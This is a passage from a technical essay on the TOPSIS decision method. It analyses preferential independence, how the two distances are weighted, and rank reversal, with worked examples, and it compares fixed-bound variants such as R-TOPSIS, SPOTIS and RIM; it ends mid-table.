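A defender of TOPSIS can reply that preferential independence is a convenient assumption and that real criteria interact. The employer might agree with both rankings of the applicants. A candidate without experience may need one outstanding strength to be worth hiring, while a very experienced one is more useful without a glaring weakness. A weighted sum would be wrong for that employer because it ties the two applicants at every level of experience.

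TOPSIS forces this one kind of interaction on every user and every group of criteria. Uneven scores across the criteria help an option below the midline and hurt one above it.

The method also misses interactions between criteria that people's preferences do have. The tenant in the earlier example prefers a parking space to a balcony when both flats are far from the office, and the reverse when both are close. If each feature scores 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the two have equal weights, TOPSIS ties the flats at every distance from the office. If parking has more weight, the flat with parking is nearer to the ideal and farther from the anti-ideal, so it wins at every distance. No choice of weights gives the tenant's preferences. An analyst who knows of such an interaction has to model it directly, for instance by replacing parking and distance with a single criterion for the time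 and trouble of getting to work.

Another reply is that nobody presented TOPSIS as a theory of utility. Opricovic and Tzeng describe a process in which analysts rank the options and propose a solution, which the decision makers can accept or reject. If they reject it, the analysts gather new information and try again. On this view, the score only has to produce a sensible proposal.

This answers most of the objection about gambles, since someone who only wants a shortlist doesn't need to average scores. It helps less with violations of preferential independence, which change the ranking itself. A manager can veto a proposal that looks wrong, but when two applicants have equal experience, the manager has no reason to suspect that the level of experience they share decided which one ranked higher. A veto offers even less protection when a program ranks hundreds of options and people look only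 at the top few. Ciardiello and Genovese also class TOPSIS among the methods based on a value function, in which a higher score means that the decision maker prefers the option, so TOPSIS should be judged by the preferences it implies.

### The importance of each distance

Opricovic and Tzeng object that the ratio ignores the relative importance of the two distances. This matters most when a decision maker cares far more about one of them. They illustrate the problem with an option equally far from both reference points, which scores 1/2. Any option farther from the anti-ideal point than from the ideal point beats it, even if that option lies farther from the ideal than the equidistant option does. For example, (1, 0.8) scores 0.56 and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.50, although the first is 0.80 from the ideal point and the second is only 0.71 from it.

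Lai, Liu and Hwang tried to deal with the problem in 1994 by measuring how satisfactory each of the two distances is and choosing the solution where the two levels of satisfaction are equal. Opricovic and Tzeng think this left open the question of the distances' relative importance.

Putting weights into the ratio does not answer it. Suppose the analyst multiplies D⁻ by α and D⁺ by β. The score becomes

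αD⁻ / (αD⁻ + βD⁺) = 1 / [1 + (β/α)(D⁺/D⁻)]

which still depends only on D⁺/D⁻, so the order stays the same. Take the lopsided and the balanced option from the first example of two reference points, with benefits and penalties avoided of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.55, 0.55). Doubling the weight of D⁻ raises their scores from 0.533 and 0.550 to 0.696 and 0.710, and the balanced option stays ahead.

In *A modified TOPSIS with a different ranking index*, Kuo (2017) faults the original score because the ranking stays the same whatever weights the decision maker gives to the two distances. Kuo instead treats the distances as two new criteria, each with its own weight in a new index. The distance from the ideal point counts as a penalty, and the distance from the anti-ideal point counts as a benefit. Based on experiments, Kuo recommends this index when there are more than two options or when the relative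 importance of the distances matters.

The simplest index of this kind is a weighted difference, wD⁻ − (1 − w)D⁺, where w is between 0 and 1. Here the weight does affect the ranking. The balanced option wins if w is below about 0.54, and the lopsided one wins if w is higher. But the user has to choose w, and a weight of 0.54 on distance from the worst point is hard to interpret. The user still has to weigh two quantities against each other, and these distances are less familiar than the original benefit and penalty.

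A weighted difference does not restore preferential independence either. For any w between about 0.39 and 0.61, the specialist still beats the all-rounder when neither has experience and loses when both have the maximum. The problem disappears completely only at the two ends, where the index uses a single distance. Ranking by nearness to the ideal point is the same as ranking by the negative of (D⁺)², which with equal weights is

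−(1 − b)² − p²

This is an additive value function, with one term for the benefit and one for the penalty. The single distance suits someone who just wants to get as close to the ideal as possible, and it satisfies the axiom that the ratio violates.

It has its own weakness when a criterion is close to its best value. Because the penalty is squared, small penalties hardly count. Starting from (0.5, 0), about 0.01 of extra benefit offsets a rise in penalty from 0 to 0.1, compared with about 0.04 in ordinary TOPSIS.

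## Rank reversal when options are added or removed

Rank reversal is a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third. It cannot happen in TOPSIS when the bounds and weights are fixed, but it can happen with observed bounds, which the original method uses, even if nobody would choose the third option.

An option always ranks ahead of one it dominates, whatever else is on the list, because the observed bounds enclose every option and the score rises with each improvement inside them. Two options can change places only if each is better than the other on at least one criterion.

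### Two dominated options that change the result

In the running example, A (0.8, 0.5) and B (0.5, 0.2) tie at 0.637 with fixed bounds of 0 and 1. With observed bounds, min-max normalisation and equal weights, they tie at 0.5 when they are the only options. Two others could join the list:

- X (0.4, 1), which has a small benefit and the maximum penalty;
- Y (0, 0.55), which has no benefit and a slightly larger penalty than A.

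A and B both dominate X and Y, so neither X nor Y is worth choosing. But adding either one breaks the tie between A and B, X in one direction and Y in the other.

| List | Benefits run from | Penalties run from | C of A | C of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, B, X | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.759 | 0.579 |
| A, B, Y | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.55 | 0.541 | 0.759 |
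| A, B, X, Y | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.759 | 0.759 |

With X in the list, A has the largest benefit, which becomes 1, and its penalty becomes (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375. Its distances are D⁺ = 0.375 and D⁻ = √(1² + 0.625²) = 1.179, so it scores 0.759. B has the smallest penalty, which becomes 0, and its benefit becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25. Its distances are D⁺ = 0.75 and D⁻ = 1.031, so it scores 0.579.

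Without X, A has the largest penalty on the list, so its normalised penalty is 1. Adding X, which has twice that penalty, widens the range and cuts A's normalised penalty to 0.375. If the options were factories and the penalty measured injuries, A would cause as many injuries as before, but they would count for less in its score because X causes more.

X barely stretches the benefit scale because it has almost as much benefit as B. A's advantage in benefit over B still covers 75% of that scale, while its disadvantage in penalty covers only 37.5% of the penalty scale. Y stretches the benefit scale instead, so A's advantage covers 37.5% of it, and barely changes the penalty scale, where A's disadvantage covers 86%.

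The same reasoning gives a rule for any extra option (b, p) that both A and B dominate. The benefits then span 0.8 − b and the penalties span p − 0.2. A wins if the penalties have the wider span, which happens when b + p is more than 1, and B wins when b + p is less than 1. If the extra option is equally likely to lie anywhere in the region that both dominate, it favours A and B half the time each.

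A ranking can reverse even when the scores are not close. Suppose A's penalty is 0.45 instead of 0.5. With fixed bounds, A now beats B by 0.663 to 0.637. With observed bounds and Y on the list, B wins by 0.759 to 0.593, a lead of 0.17. Adding X to that list puts A back in front, by 0.795 to 0.759, even though X is dominated and comes last with 0.309.

This makes the ranking easy to manipulate. A firm that offers a good but expensive product could arrange for an accomplice to submit a worse product at an absurd price. That bid could not win, but it would make the firm's own price look moderate.

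### Normalisation and moving reference points

An extra option can affect the scores by changing the normalisation, and therefore the effective weights, and by moving the ideal or anti-ideal point. An analyst can separate these effects by holding either the normalisation or the ideal and anti-ideal points fixed while recalculating the other with the new option included.

| What responds to the list | With X: A, B | With Y: A, B |
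|---|---|---|
| Neither (fixed bounds) | 0.637, 0.637 | 0.637, 0.637 |
| Reference points only | 0.681, 0.729 | 0.728, 0.670 |
| Normalisation only | 0.724, 0.557 | 0.546, 0.737 |
| Both (observed bounds) | 0.759, 0.579 | 0.541, 0.759 |

Either effect can break the tie alone, and here they work against each other. X moves the anti-ideal point from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 1). B has the smaller penalty, so it is now farther from that point than A is, which helps B. But X also makes the penalty scale twice as wide as the benefit scale. This halves the effective weight of the penalty relative to the benefit, which helps A more than the first effect helps B.

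The same extra option can help different options under different normalisations. Suppose the analyst replaces the penalty with the penalty avoided and divides each criterion by its maximum. A dominated option cannot raise a maximum, so X does not change the normalisation and only moves the anti-ideal point. B then wins by 0.729 to 0.681, whereas A wins with min-max normalisation.

Vector normalisation uses every figure in the column, so adding even an option in the middle of the range changes the scores. With only A and B, B leads by 0.637 to 0.363. Adding X narrows B's lead to 0.708 against 0.690.

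Researchers have disagreed about which cause matters. According to *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aires and Ferreira, 2018), Kong argued in 2011 that vector normalisation was the main cause, but also wanted to hold the ideal points constant. *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method* (García-Cascales and Lamata, 2012) proposes changes to Hwang and Yoon's algorithm that address both the normalisation and the reference points. The table supports changing both, because the result still depends on X and Y when only one is changed.

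### Types of reversal

Aires and Ferreira reviewed 130 articles from 1980 to 2015 and distinguished five types of reversal. They noted that nobody had tested TOPSIS for the last three types. However, the TOPSIS formula is enough to work out whether these reversals can occur, at least with min-max normalisation.

| Type | Observed bounds | Fixed bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adding or removing an option changes the order of the others | Possible | Impossible |
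| 2. Replacing a losing option with a worse one changes the winner | Possible | Impossible |
| 3. Adding or removing an option makes the ranking intransitive | Impossible within one list | Impossible |
| 4. Splitting the problem into smaller ones gives an intransitive set of rankings | Possible | Impossible |
| 5. Removing a criterion on which all options are equal changes the order | Impossible | Possible |

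In an example of the second type, B wins against A (0.8, 0.45) and Y. Replacing Y with (0, 1), which has the same benefit as Y but a larger penalty, makes A win by 0.795 to 0.759.

The fourth type can produce a cycle. When there are only two options, min-max normalisation gives the better figure on each criterion a 1 and the worse figure a 0, however close they are. With three equally weighted criteria, the option that is better on two of them scores 0.586 and the other scores 0.414. TOPSIS then amounts to majority rule among the criteria, which can produce the same cycle as the three voters in de Neufville's example. When the options (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0.5) are compared in pairs, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. When all three are ranked together, each scores 0.5.

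Only the last type of reversal needs fixed bounds to occur, as in the earlier case of the specialist and the all-rounder with equal experience. Fixing the bounds therefore prevents the other three types but makes this one possible.

Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, separate reversals caused by a change in the set of options from those caused by the structure of the method. They also distinguish the addition of a clone, which is a copy or near-copy of an existing option. An exact copy never changes the observed bounds, so it has no effect on TOPSIS with min-max normalisation. It does have an effect with vector normalisation, because its values are included in the denominators.

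### How research on TOPSIS developed

The debate over rank reversal began with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). In 1983 Belton and Gear showed that adding an option could change an AHP ranking. Saaty, who had developed the method, and Vargas replied the following year. AHP has dominated the subject ever since. Of the 130 articles that Aires and Ferreira found, 99 were about AHP and only three were specifically about TOPSIS.

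Shih and colleagues credit Triantaphyllou with the first report of the problem in TOPSIS, around the turn of the century. Two simulation studies had in fact already included the method, one by Buede and Maxwell in 1995 and one by Zanakis and colleagues in 1998. What Triantaphyllou (2000), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making Methods*, contributed was a set of tests for any ranking method:

1. The winner should stay the same when a worse option replaces a losing one.
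2. If the options are compared two at a time, the results should be transitive.
3. Those results, taken together, should agree with the ranking of the full list.

In *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, Wang and Triantaphyllou (2006) later applied the tests to ELECTRE, a family of methods that compares options in pairs. They mention that TOPSIS also shows such irregularities, but cite only their own unpublished results. The examples in the previous section confirm this for TOPSIS with min-max normalisation, where the winner changes when Y gets worse and comparing three options in pairs produces a cycle.

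Wang and Luo showed in *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) that rank reversal also occurs outside AHP. They gave numerical examples for TOPSIS, simple additive weighting, the Borda-Kendall method of combining rankings, and a cross-evaluation method used to measure efficiency.

Shih and colleagues use an example with four options and four criteria to show the influence of weights. The example also contains a rank reversal when the weights are held equal. Under vector normalisation, the third option beats the second by 0.361 to 0.359. Deleting the top-ranked first option puts the second ahead of the third by 0.452 to 0.411. The deletion lowers the best figure on the first criterion from 36 to 28. The second option scores 25 on that criterion, so its shortfall drops from 11 to 3, while the third option's drops from 8 to 0. The second option gains more because the distance calculation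 squares the shortfalls.

Shih and Shyur have since tried to find out exactly when reversals occur. According to their 2026 paper with Hu, the two had earlier identified six conditions, three of which could trigger a reversal. Those conditions apply to Chebyshev distance, which counts only the largest difference on any criterion.

### The gap function and the four scenarios

The 2026 paper starts from the condition for one option, P, to rank above another, Q. Multiplying out the two fractions in C(P) > C(Q) leaves

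δ = D⁻(P) × D⁺(Q) − D⁺(P) × D⁻(Q) > 0

Shih and colleagues call δ the gap. If P was ahead and adding an option makes the gap negative, the order has reversed. Calculating the gap requires all four new distances, so it gives the same information as calculating the two new scores, but it simplifies the algebra by removing the fractions.

They use the gap to analyse a new option that raises the best figure on one benefit criterion, with each criterion divided by its maximum. P starts ahead of Q, and they distinguish four scenarios:

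| Effect of the new option | Their conclusion |
|---|---|
| It leaves the best figure unchanged | No reversal |
| It raises the best figure, and P is worse than Q on that criterion | No reversal |
| It raises the best figure, and P is better than Q on that criterion | Reversal possible if P and Q are close |
| It raises the best figure, and P and Q are equal on that criterion | No reversal |

Their example uses fighter aircraft from Hwang and Yoon's book, with three equally weighted benefits.

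| Aircraft | Speed | Range | Payload | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 0.203 |
| Second | 2.5 | 2,700 | 18,000 | 0.786 |
| Third | 1.8 | 2,000 | 21,000 | 0.380 |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 1,800 | 20,000 | 0.378 |

Shih and colleagues add a fifth aircraft with a speed of 2.0, a range of 2,700 and a payload of 21,000. It matches the best figures for range and payload without exceeding them, so the order of the other four stays the same. They then increase the fifth aircraft's range. The third aircraft's advantage over the fourth depends heavily on its longer range, and this advantage shrinks as the range scale stretches. When the fifth aircraft's range reaches 1.2 times the old maximum, the fourth aircraft scores 0.310 and the third 0.307. Shih and colleagues put the switch at that ratio, but the formula gives about 1.13. At three times the old maximum, the fourth aircraft's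 lead is larger, at 0.194 to 0.162.

The example is sound, but the general claims are too strong. Rank reversal is possible in the last scenario because preferential independence fails. The specialist and the all-rounder swapped ranks when their shared level of experience changed, and adding a very experienced newcomer changes that level for both of them when experience is divided by its maximum.

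Suppose two applicants, a specialist and an all-rounder, each have 10 years' experience. The specialist scores 1 on the test and 0 in the interview, and the all-rounder scores 0.5 on both. A third applicant has no experience and scores 0 on the test and 1 in the interview. Dividing each applicant's experience by the maximum turns 10 years into 1, and the all-rounder beats the specialist by 0.634 to 0.586. Adding a fourth applicant with 40 years' experience and zero on the test and interview raises the maximum to 40, so 10 years becomes 0.25 and the specialist beats the all-rounder by 0.452 to 0.421.

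The ranking also reverses in the second scenario, where the all-rounder has only 9 years' experience. The all-rounder still leads at first, by 0.616 to 0.586. After the newcomer arrives, the specialist leads by 0.452 to 0.414, although the all-rounder had less to lose on experience.

The ranking is guaranteed to stay stable only if both the best and worst figures are unchanged. X and Y change the result by moving the anti-ideal point, even though the ideal point stays where it is. To prevent rank reversal, Shih and colleagues require both points to stay fixed, but none of their four scenarios covers a new worst figure.

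They say reversals are likely only between options with small margins, and suggest checking gaps of less than 0.001, especially near the top of the ranking. The all-rounder's lead of 0.048 and B's lead of 0.17 would both pass that check, but adding one option overturns each.

Changing the distance measure does not reliably prevent rank reversal either. With min-max normalisation, the fourth aircraft overtakes the second once the newcomer's range is about 2.0 times the old maximum under Manhattan distance and about 2.6 times under straight-line distance, so straight-line distance is more resistant to reversal in this case. With maximum normalisation, however, Manhattan distance avoids the reversal in the original example because it ranks the fourth aircraft ahead of the third both before and after the newcomer is added.

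### How often reversals happen

Simulations give a rough comparison of how often different methods reverse rankings. Zanakis and colleagues tested eight methods by adding a new option to random problems, and Aires and Ferreira summarise the results. Simple additive weighting and a multiplicative method produced no reversals. TOPSIS had the next fewest, followed by four versions of AHP, and ELECTRE had the most. Reversals were more common with more options, while the number of criteria mattered less. They were also more common with equal weights than with weights drawn from a uniform distribution.

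The absence of reversals in additive weighting seems to contradict Wang and Luo, who found them in that method. The difference can come from the normalisation. A weighted sum can reverse the ranking if min-max normalisation takes its bounds from the options on the list, but not if the figures are fixed. When the options are B, Y and A, with A at (0.8, 0.45), the equal-weight average of the normalised figures puts B ahead of A by 0.813 to 0.643. Adding X puts A ahead by 0.844 to 0.813.

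Buede and Maxwell's results were less favourable to TOPSIS. They ran 32,000 trials for each method and compared its choice with that of a multi-attribute value function, which is immune to reversal. AHP seldom disagreed with the value function, and rarely by much, while TOPSIS disagreed more often and by more. But such disagreement is not the same as rank reversal. TOPSIS squares the weights and takes account of spread, so it can disagree with an additive value function even when no option is added or removed.

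The choice of normalisation also affects how often ranks reverse. In a 2016 study, Aires and Ferreira found fewer reversals with maximum normalisation than with min-max, vector or sum normalisation. One likely reason is that a new option changes maximum normalisation only if it has the highest value yet on some criterion. Min-max normalisation also changes with a new lowest value, and vector normalisation changes with any nonzero value.

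Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024) aim to improve on earlier simulations of this kind, focusing on methods whose rankings can contain ties. A simulation that deletes options at random may still be a poor guide to practice, because options are seldom removed from real lists at random. For example, a winning bidder may withdraw, or an analyst may delete the obvious losers.

How often TOPSIS reverses a ranking depends on how the simulation generates its options, so no single percentage can describe it. Min-max normalisation produces no reversals if every new option falls inside the existing bounds, but reversals can be common when many of the new options are extreme.

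### Is rank reversal an error?

The usual objection to rank reversal is that it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If A is better than B, adding an option worse than both should not make B better than A. Saaty (2015), in *Rank Preservation and Reversal in Decision Making*, rejects this as a general rule, arguing that people judge how good something is by comparison, so a used car looks worse beside a new car than beside another used one. Saaty would preserve ranks in established systems, such as military promotion and college admissions, but let them change in exploratory decisions, such as shopping around or interviewing candidates.

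Mazurek and Calvo take a middle position, saying that reversal alone does not prove a method is flawed, but that analysts need to know which reversals are artefacts. A good defence of reversal in TOPSIS should explain why X favours A and Y favours B.

Shih and colleagues defend the method by arguing that many published examples may show the normal behaviour of non-dominated options rather than true reversal. In these examples, no option dominates another, so each could rank first under some set of weights. But adding X leaves a person's preferences unchanged, unlike changing the weights, and Shih and colleagues accept that reversals also occur when the weights stay the same. Their argument would also rule out every possible example, since two options can change places only if neither dominates the other.

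A better defence is that the weights are at fault, and that the analyst should revise them whenever the range of a criterion changes. Schoner and Wedley proposed a version of AHP in 1989 that requires this. With X on the list, the penalty range is twice the benefit range, so a user who values the two equally per unit should give the penalty twice the weight. These weights restore the tie between A and B in a weighted sum, but in TOPSIS they leave B ahead by 0.729 to 0.681, because they cancel the change in normalisation but not the movement of the anti-ideal point.

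#### When the list carries information

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that a reasonable person's choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Someone might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. From the offer of cocaine, the person learns something about the host, and so about what the visit would be like.

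X could also provide information about A and B. If all three were drugs from one manufacturer, the severe side effects of X might make a doctor suspicious of the other two. The doctor should then revise the estimated penalties of A and B. TOPSIS leaves those estimates alone and makes every penalty count for less, even though the side effects of X suggest that A and B may be more dangerous than estimated.

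Saaty's example of interviews suggests a different kind of learning, since an employer who has met only two candidates may not know what a good one looks like. Similarly, a person who learns from X that penalties can reach 1 might decide that 0.5 is moderate. But people keep what they have learned if X is withdrawn, whereas TOPSIS returns to the old scores.

Some choices depend on how an option ranks among those available. Saaty describes a dinner guest who politely avoids the most expensive dish and orders the second most expensive. Sen has a similar example about not taking the largest slice of cake. This reasoning fits the addition of X well, because A has the largest penalty until X is added, and a person might be unwilling to choose the most harmful option available. But Y also has a larger penalty than A, so adding Y should make A more acceptable too, yet TOPSIS then favours B.

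In Saaty's hat example, a woman slightly prefers hat A to hat B, but may switch to B when the shop finds a second hat identical to A, because she wants a hat that nobody else has. TOPSIS with min-max normalisation would miss this preference because it ignores copies. With vector normalisation, a copy can change the score in the wrong direction. In the running example, adding a copy of option A raises A's score from 0.363 to 0.373.

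#### Decoys

People's choices also show a pattern that resembles rank reversal in TOPSIS. In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto asked people to choose between products such as beers, cars and restaurants. People were more likely to choose a product when the options also included a decoy that it dominated but the other product did not. One explanation they considered was that a decoy can widen the range on a criterion, which makes a given difference on that criterion seem smaller.

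Saaty describes a commercial example of rank reversal. A manufacturer sells a cheap car and a better, more expensive one. It then advertises a third car, which it never builds, with the advantages of the better car at a much higher price. Buyers switch from the cheap car to the better one.

TOPSIS reproduces this. If B is the cheap car, A is the better one and the phantom is (0.8, 1), adding the phantom moves A from a tie at 0.5 to a lead of 0.759 to 0.500. So TOPSIS may predict some purchases better than a method with fixed bounds would. That is a poor reason to use it for advice, since a buyer who asks for help presumably wants protection from such tricks. The experiment also has little bearing on X and Y, because both A and B dominate each of them, so neither is a decoy for one product in particular.

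#### Bargaining and the ideal point

A respectable theory of choice can still take its ideal point from the available options. Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 bargaining solution, for example, applies when two people must agree on an outcome and each gets a fixed fallback if they fail. The ideal point gives each person the largest gain they could get from any acceptable agreement. The solution is the best outcome that gives both people the same fraction of their own largest gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky deliberately gave up independence of irrelevant alternatives, which John Nash's earlier solution satisfies, because a person who could have gained more may have a stronger claim.

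Adding X or Y would not affect this solution. If benefit and penalty avoided are the two people's gains, and the fallback is 0 for both, the largest gain for each person is 0.8. A gives the first person 100% of that gain and the second 62.5%, and B does the reverse. These percentages stay the same when X or Y is added, because a dominated option cannot raise the largest gain and the fallback does not depend on the worst outcome on the list. The theory therefore does not justify an anti-ideal point that moves with the worst options.

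It comes closer to supporting the reversal among the aircraft, where the new one raises the best available range. But the argument for the bargaining solution rests on fairness between people, which doesn't apply to speed, range and payload. An air force that needs to fly 1,900 miles can use the third aircraft but not the fourth, however far the new aircraft flies.

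## Choosing the best and worst points

Fixing the bounds in advance prevents rank reversal in TOPSIS, but someone has to choose them. If the normalisation, the weights and both reference points are constants, an option's score depends only on its own figures, so adding or removing other options cannot change the order of the rest.

Costa and colleagues demonstrate this by adding an eleventh option, with values of 25, 30, 25 and 45, to the ten they use to test vetoes. The new option ranks last. With min-max normalisation and observed bounds, it lowers the worst value from 58 to 25 on the first criterion and from 50 to 30 on the second. Option A5 has the best value on both, so its score stays at 0.712. Option A7's score rises from 0.618 to 0.721, which moves it into first place ahead of A5. If the worst value is fixed at 20 on every criterion and the original best values are kept, A7 leads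 A5 by the same margin with or without the new option.

### Why fixing one part is not enough

In 2012, García-Cascales and Lamata proposed an "absolute mode" of TOPSIS, in which the analyst adds two imaginary options, one with the highest possible value on every criterion and one with the lowest. The ideal and anti-ideal points then always lie at the ends of each criterion's range. According to Costa and colleagues, García-Cascales and Lamata also recommended maximum normalisation. The combination works as long as every option stays within the ranges, because the maximum for each criterion then stays the same.

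*El método TOPSIS relativo vs. absoluto* (Ceballos, Lamata and colleagues, 2013) describes the absolute mode with vector normalisation instead, and adding an option can then reverse the ranking. In the running example, the two imaginary options are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and B (0.5, 0.2) leads A (0.8, 0.5) by 0.662 to 0.611. Adding X (0.4, 1), which both A and B dominate, puts A ahead by 0.644 to 0.629. X lies inside the ranges, so the best and worst points still represent the same benefits and penalties. But X increases the penalty's denominator far more than the benefit's, so the penalty's effective weight falls from 21% above the benefit's to 5% below it.

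A proposal from 2026 has a similar weakness. Shih and colleagues conclude that fixed reference points are both necessary and sufficient to prevent reversal. They add a single reference option to the list, with the highest figure on each benefit and the lowest on each penalty, and leave it out of the final ranking. The ideal point is then equal to the weights and the anti-ideal point is 0 on every criterion. (The reference option has only best values, so the analyst has to enter the zeros separately.)

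The method still divides each criterion by its largest value among the listed options. A penalty x becomes 1 − x/max. The reference option has the smallest penalty, so including it does not keep that maximum fixed. In the table, the reference option is (1, 0), and the reversed penalty counts as a benefit.

| Options added to A, B and the reference option | Largest benefit | Largest penalty | C of A | C of B |
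|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| (0.4, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0.774 | 0.669 |
| (0.4, 2) and (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.507 | 0.522 |

The option (0.4, 2) has the worst penalty so far, and adding it puts A ahead of B. The option (3, 2) has a higher benefit than the reference option, and adding it puts B ahead again. The ideal point is (1, 1) and the anti-ideal point is (0, 0) in all three rows, but these coordinates stand for different benefits and penalties in each row. To keep their meaning fixed, the analyst has to divide by figures declared in advance.

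### R-TOPSIS

Aires and Ferreira (2022), in *A New Multi-Criteria Approach for Sustainable Material Selection Problem*, set out a method that does so. They first proposed it in 2019 under the name R-TOPSIS. For each criterion, the user declares a domain, which runs from the lowest possible figure, d₁, to the highest, d₂. The normalised figure is either

n = x / d₂

or

n = (x − d₁) / (d₂ − d₁)

The analyst multiplies n by the weight w, then calculates the distances and the score as usual. In the version that divides by d₂, the ideal point is w for a benefit criterion and w × d₁/d₂ for a penalty. The anti-ideal point is w × d₁/d₂ for a benefit criterion and w for a penalty.

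Aires and Ferreira print the same reference points for the min-max version, but there the lower one should be 0. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (Anagnostopoulou, Sotiropoulos and Tserpes, 2024) repeats the mistake in describing the method, which it uses to compare nine designs for a fuselage panel. Suppose the domain for an alloy's strength is 200 to 300. The printed anti-ideal point would then lie two-thirds of the way up the scale. On strength alone, an alloy at 200 would score 0.40 and a stronger one at 250 would score 0.25. The mistake does not affect Aires and Ferreira's examples, because they divide by d₂ instead.

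No rank reversals occurred in 4,800 simulated problems or in 13 published problems about choosing materials. The formula already guarantees that there will be none for options inside the domain. The tests did not include removing a criterion on which all options are equal, and doing that can still change the order.

### SPOTIS and ideal points inside the range

SPOTIS, the Stable Preference Ordering Towards Ideal Solution, dates from 2020 and has no anti-ideal point. Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, ask the user for a lower bound, an upper bound and an ideal value s on each criterion. An option's distance from the ideal is

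d = w₁|x₁ − s₁| / (max₁ − min₁) + … + wₙ|xₙ − sₙ| / (maxₙ − minₙ)

where min and max are the declared bounds and the weights add up to 1. The option with the smallest d ranks first.

If each criterion's ideal value is the best end of its range, d equals 1 minus the weighted average of the rescaled figures. SPOTIS then gives the same ranking as a weighted sum with fixed bounds. It therefore satisfies preferential independence, which TOPSIS violates, and a user can drop a criterion on which all the options are equal without changing the ranking.

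The ideal value can also lie inside the range, which is the main idea of the reference ideal method (RIM) that Cables, Lamata and Verdegay published in 2016. The user sets a range and an ideal interval for each criterion. Values inside the interval score 1, and scores outside it fall linearly to 0 at the ends of the range. The method then applies the weights and calculates relative closeness as TOPSIS does.

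Cables, Lamata and Verdegay (2020), in *The Reference Ideal Method and the Pythagorean fuzzy numbers*, give the example of an employer who wants a researcher aged between 30 and 40 and has candidates aged from 23 to 70. If the range is 23 to 70, the Reference Ideal Method (RIM) gives a 55-year-old 0.50 for age and a 25-year-old 0.29. Being five years too young lowers the score more than being fifteen years too old, only because the youngest candidate is 7 years below the ideal interval while the oldest is 30 years above it. If an 18-year-old applied and the employer extended the range, the 25-year-old's score would double to 0.58. RIM prevents rank reversal only if the range is set independently of the candidates.

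An ideal value inside the range makes sense for age but seldom for price. Dezert and colleagues compare four small cars on price, fuel consumption, carbon dioxide emissions, tank size and boot space. In one version, the buyer hopes for a price of €15,300 and emissions of 115 grams per kilometre. The Toyota is better on both, at €15,000 and 99 grams, but SPOTIS still adds both differences to its distance from the ideal. If only values worse than the buyer hoped for added to the distance, the Toyota's would drop from 0.184 to 0.077, and the Volkswagen would replace the Suzuki in first place. TOPSIS-RAD avoids the problem by replacing any figure better than the desired level with that level, so the excess neither helps nor hurts an option.

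### What each method requires

The remaining proposals differ mainly in where the fixed figures come from. In 2011, Chen, Kilgour and Hipel took them from outside benchmarks and normalised the distances from these benchmarks instead of the raw figures. Kong based them on the decision maker's preferences in *Rank Reversal and Rank Preservation in TOPSIS* (2011). Costa and colleagues object that Kong's approach limits the user's freedom, because the declared figures must be at least as extreme as those on the list. In *Ingenious Solution for the Rank Reversal Problem of TOPSIS Method*, Yang uses the highest and lowest figures on record and calls the result NR-TOPSIS.

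| Method | Year | What the user supplies besides the weights | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kilgour and Hipel | 2011 | Benchmarks from outside the list | Options far from the benchmarks can distort the ranking |
| Kong | 2011 | A best and worst figure at least as extreme as those observed | One extreme option forces a wide range |
| Absolute mode | 2012 | The ends of each criterion's range | Reversal if the analyst uses vector normalisation |
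| RIM | 2016 | A range and an ideal interval | Missing the interval can cost more on one side than on the other |
| R-TOPSIS | 2019 | The lowest and highest possible figures | A wide domain shrinks real differences |
| SPOTIS | 2020 | Two bounds and an ideal value | No general rule for choosing the bounds |
| NR-TOPSIS | 2020 | The highest and lowest figures on record | A new record moves the bounds |
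| TOPSIS-RAD | 2026 | A vetoed level and a desired level | Both levels also change the trade-offs |
| Reference option | 2026 | One option with the best figures | A new maximum rescales the criterion |

When they work, all of these methods make the ranking depend on figures that somebody supplies instead of on the other options. Shih and colleagues criticise SPOTIS because its results may depend heavily on the chosen reference values, and users may lack the expertise to choose them. Shih and colleagues' own reference option requires the same kind of judgement about how good a figure can be.

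### A bound is a hidden weight

SPOTIS divides each criterion's weight by the width of its range, so widening the range has the same effect as lowering the weight. TOPSIS with fixed bounds behaves similarly. In the table, the weights are equal, the benefit runs from 0 to 1, and only the worst penalty changes. Higher TOPSIS scores and smaller SPOTIS distances are better.

| Declared worst penalty | TOPSIS score: A | TOPSIS score: B | SPOTIS distance: A | SPOTIS distance: B |
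|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.581 | 0.517 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.774 | 0.669 | 0.225 | 0.300 |

With the weights and both options unchanged, A wins under both methods when the worst penalty is above 1, and B wins when it is between 0.6 and 1. A has the larger benefit and the larger penalty. Its penalty of 0.5 takes up 25% of the scale when the worst penalty is 2, and 83% when it is 0.6.

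Dezert and colleagues say that the user chooses the weights independently of the bounds. Their car example shows how much this can matter. They give price a weight of 5, fuel consumption and emissions 4 each, boot space 3 and tank size 1, then divide each weight by the total. Their bounds are €14,000 to €16,000 for price, 3 to 8 for fuel consumption and 80 to 140 for emissions. Another analyst might prefer scales that start at zero and set the bounds at €0 to €20,000 for price, 0 to 10 for fuel consumption and 0 to 200 for emissions, without changing the weights or the other two ranges.

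| Car | Distance with the published bounds | Distance with scales from zero |
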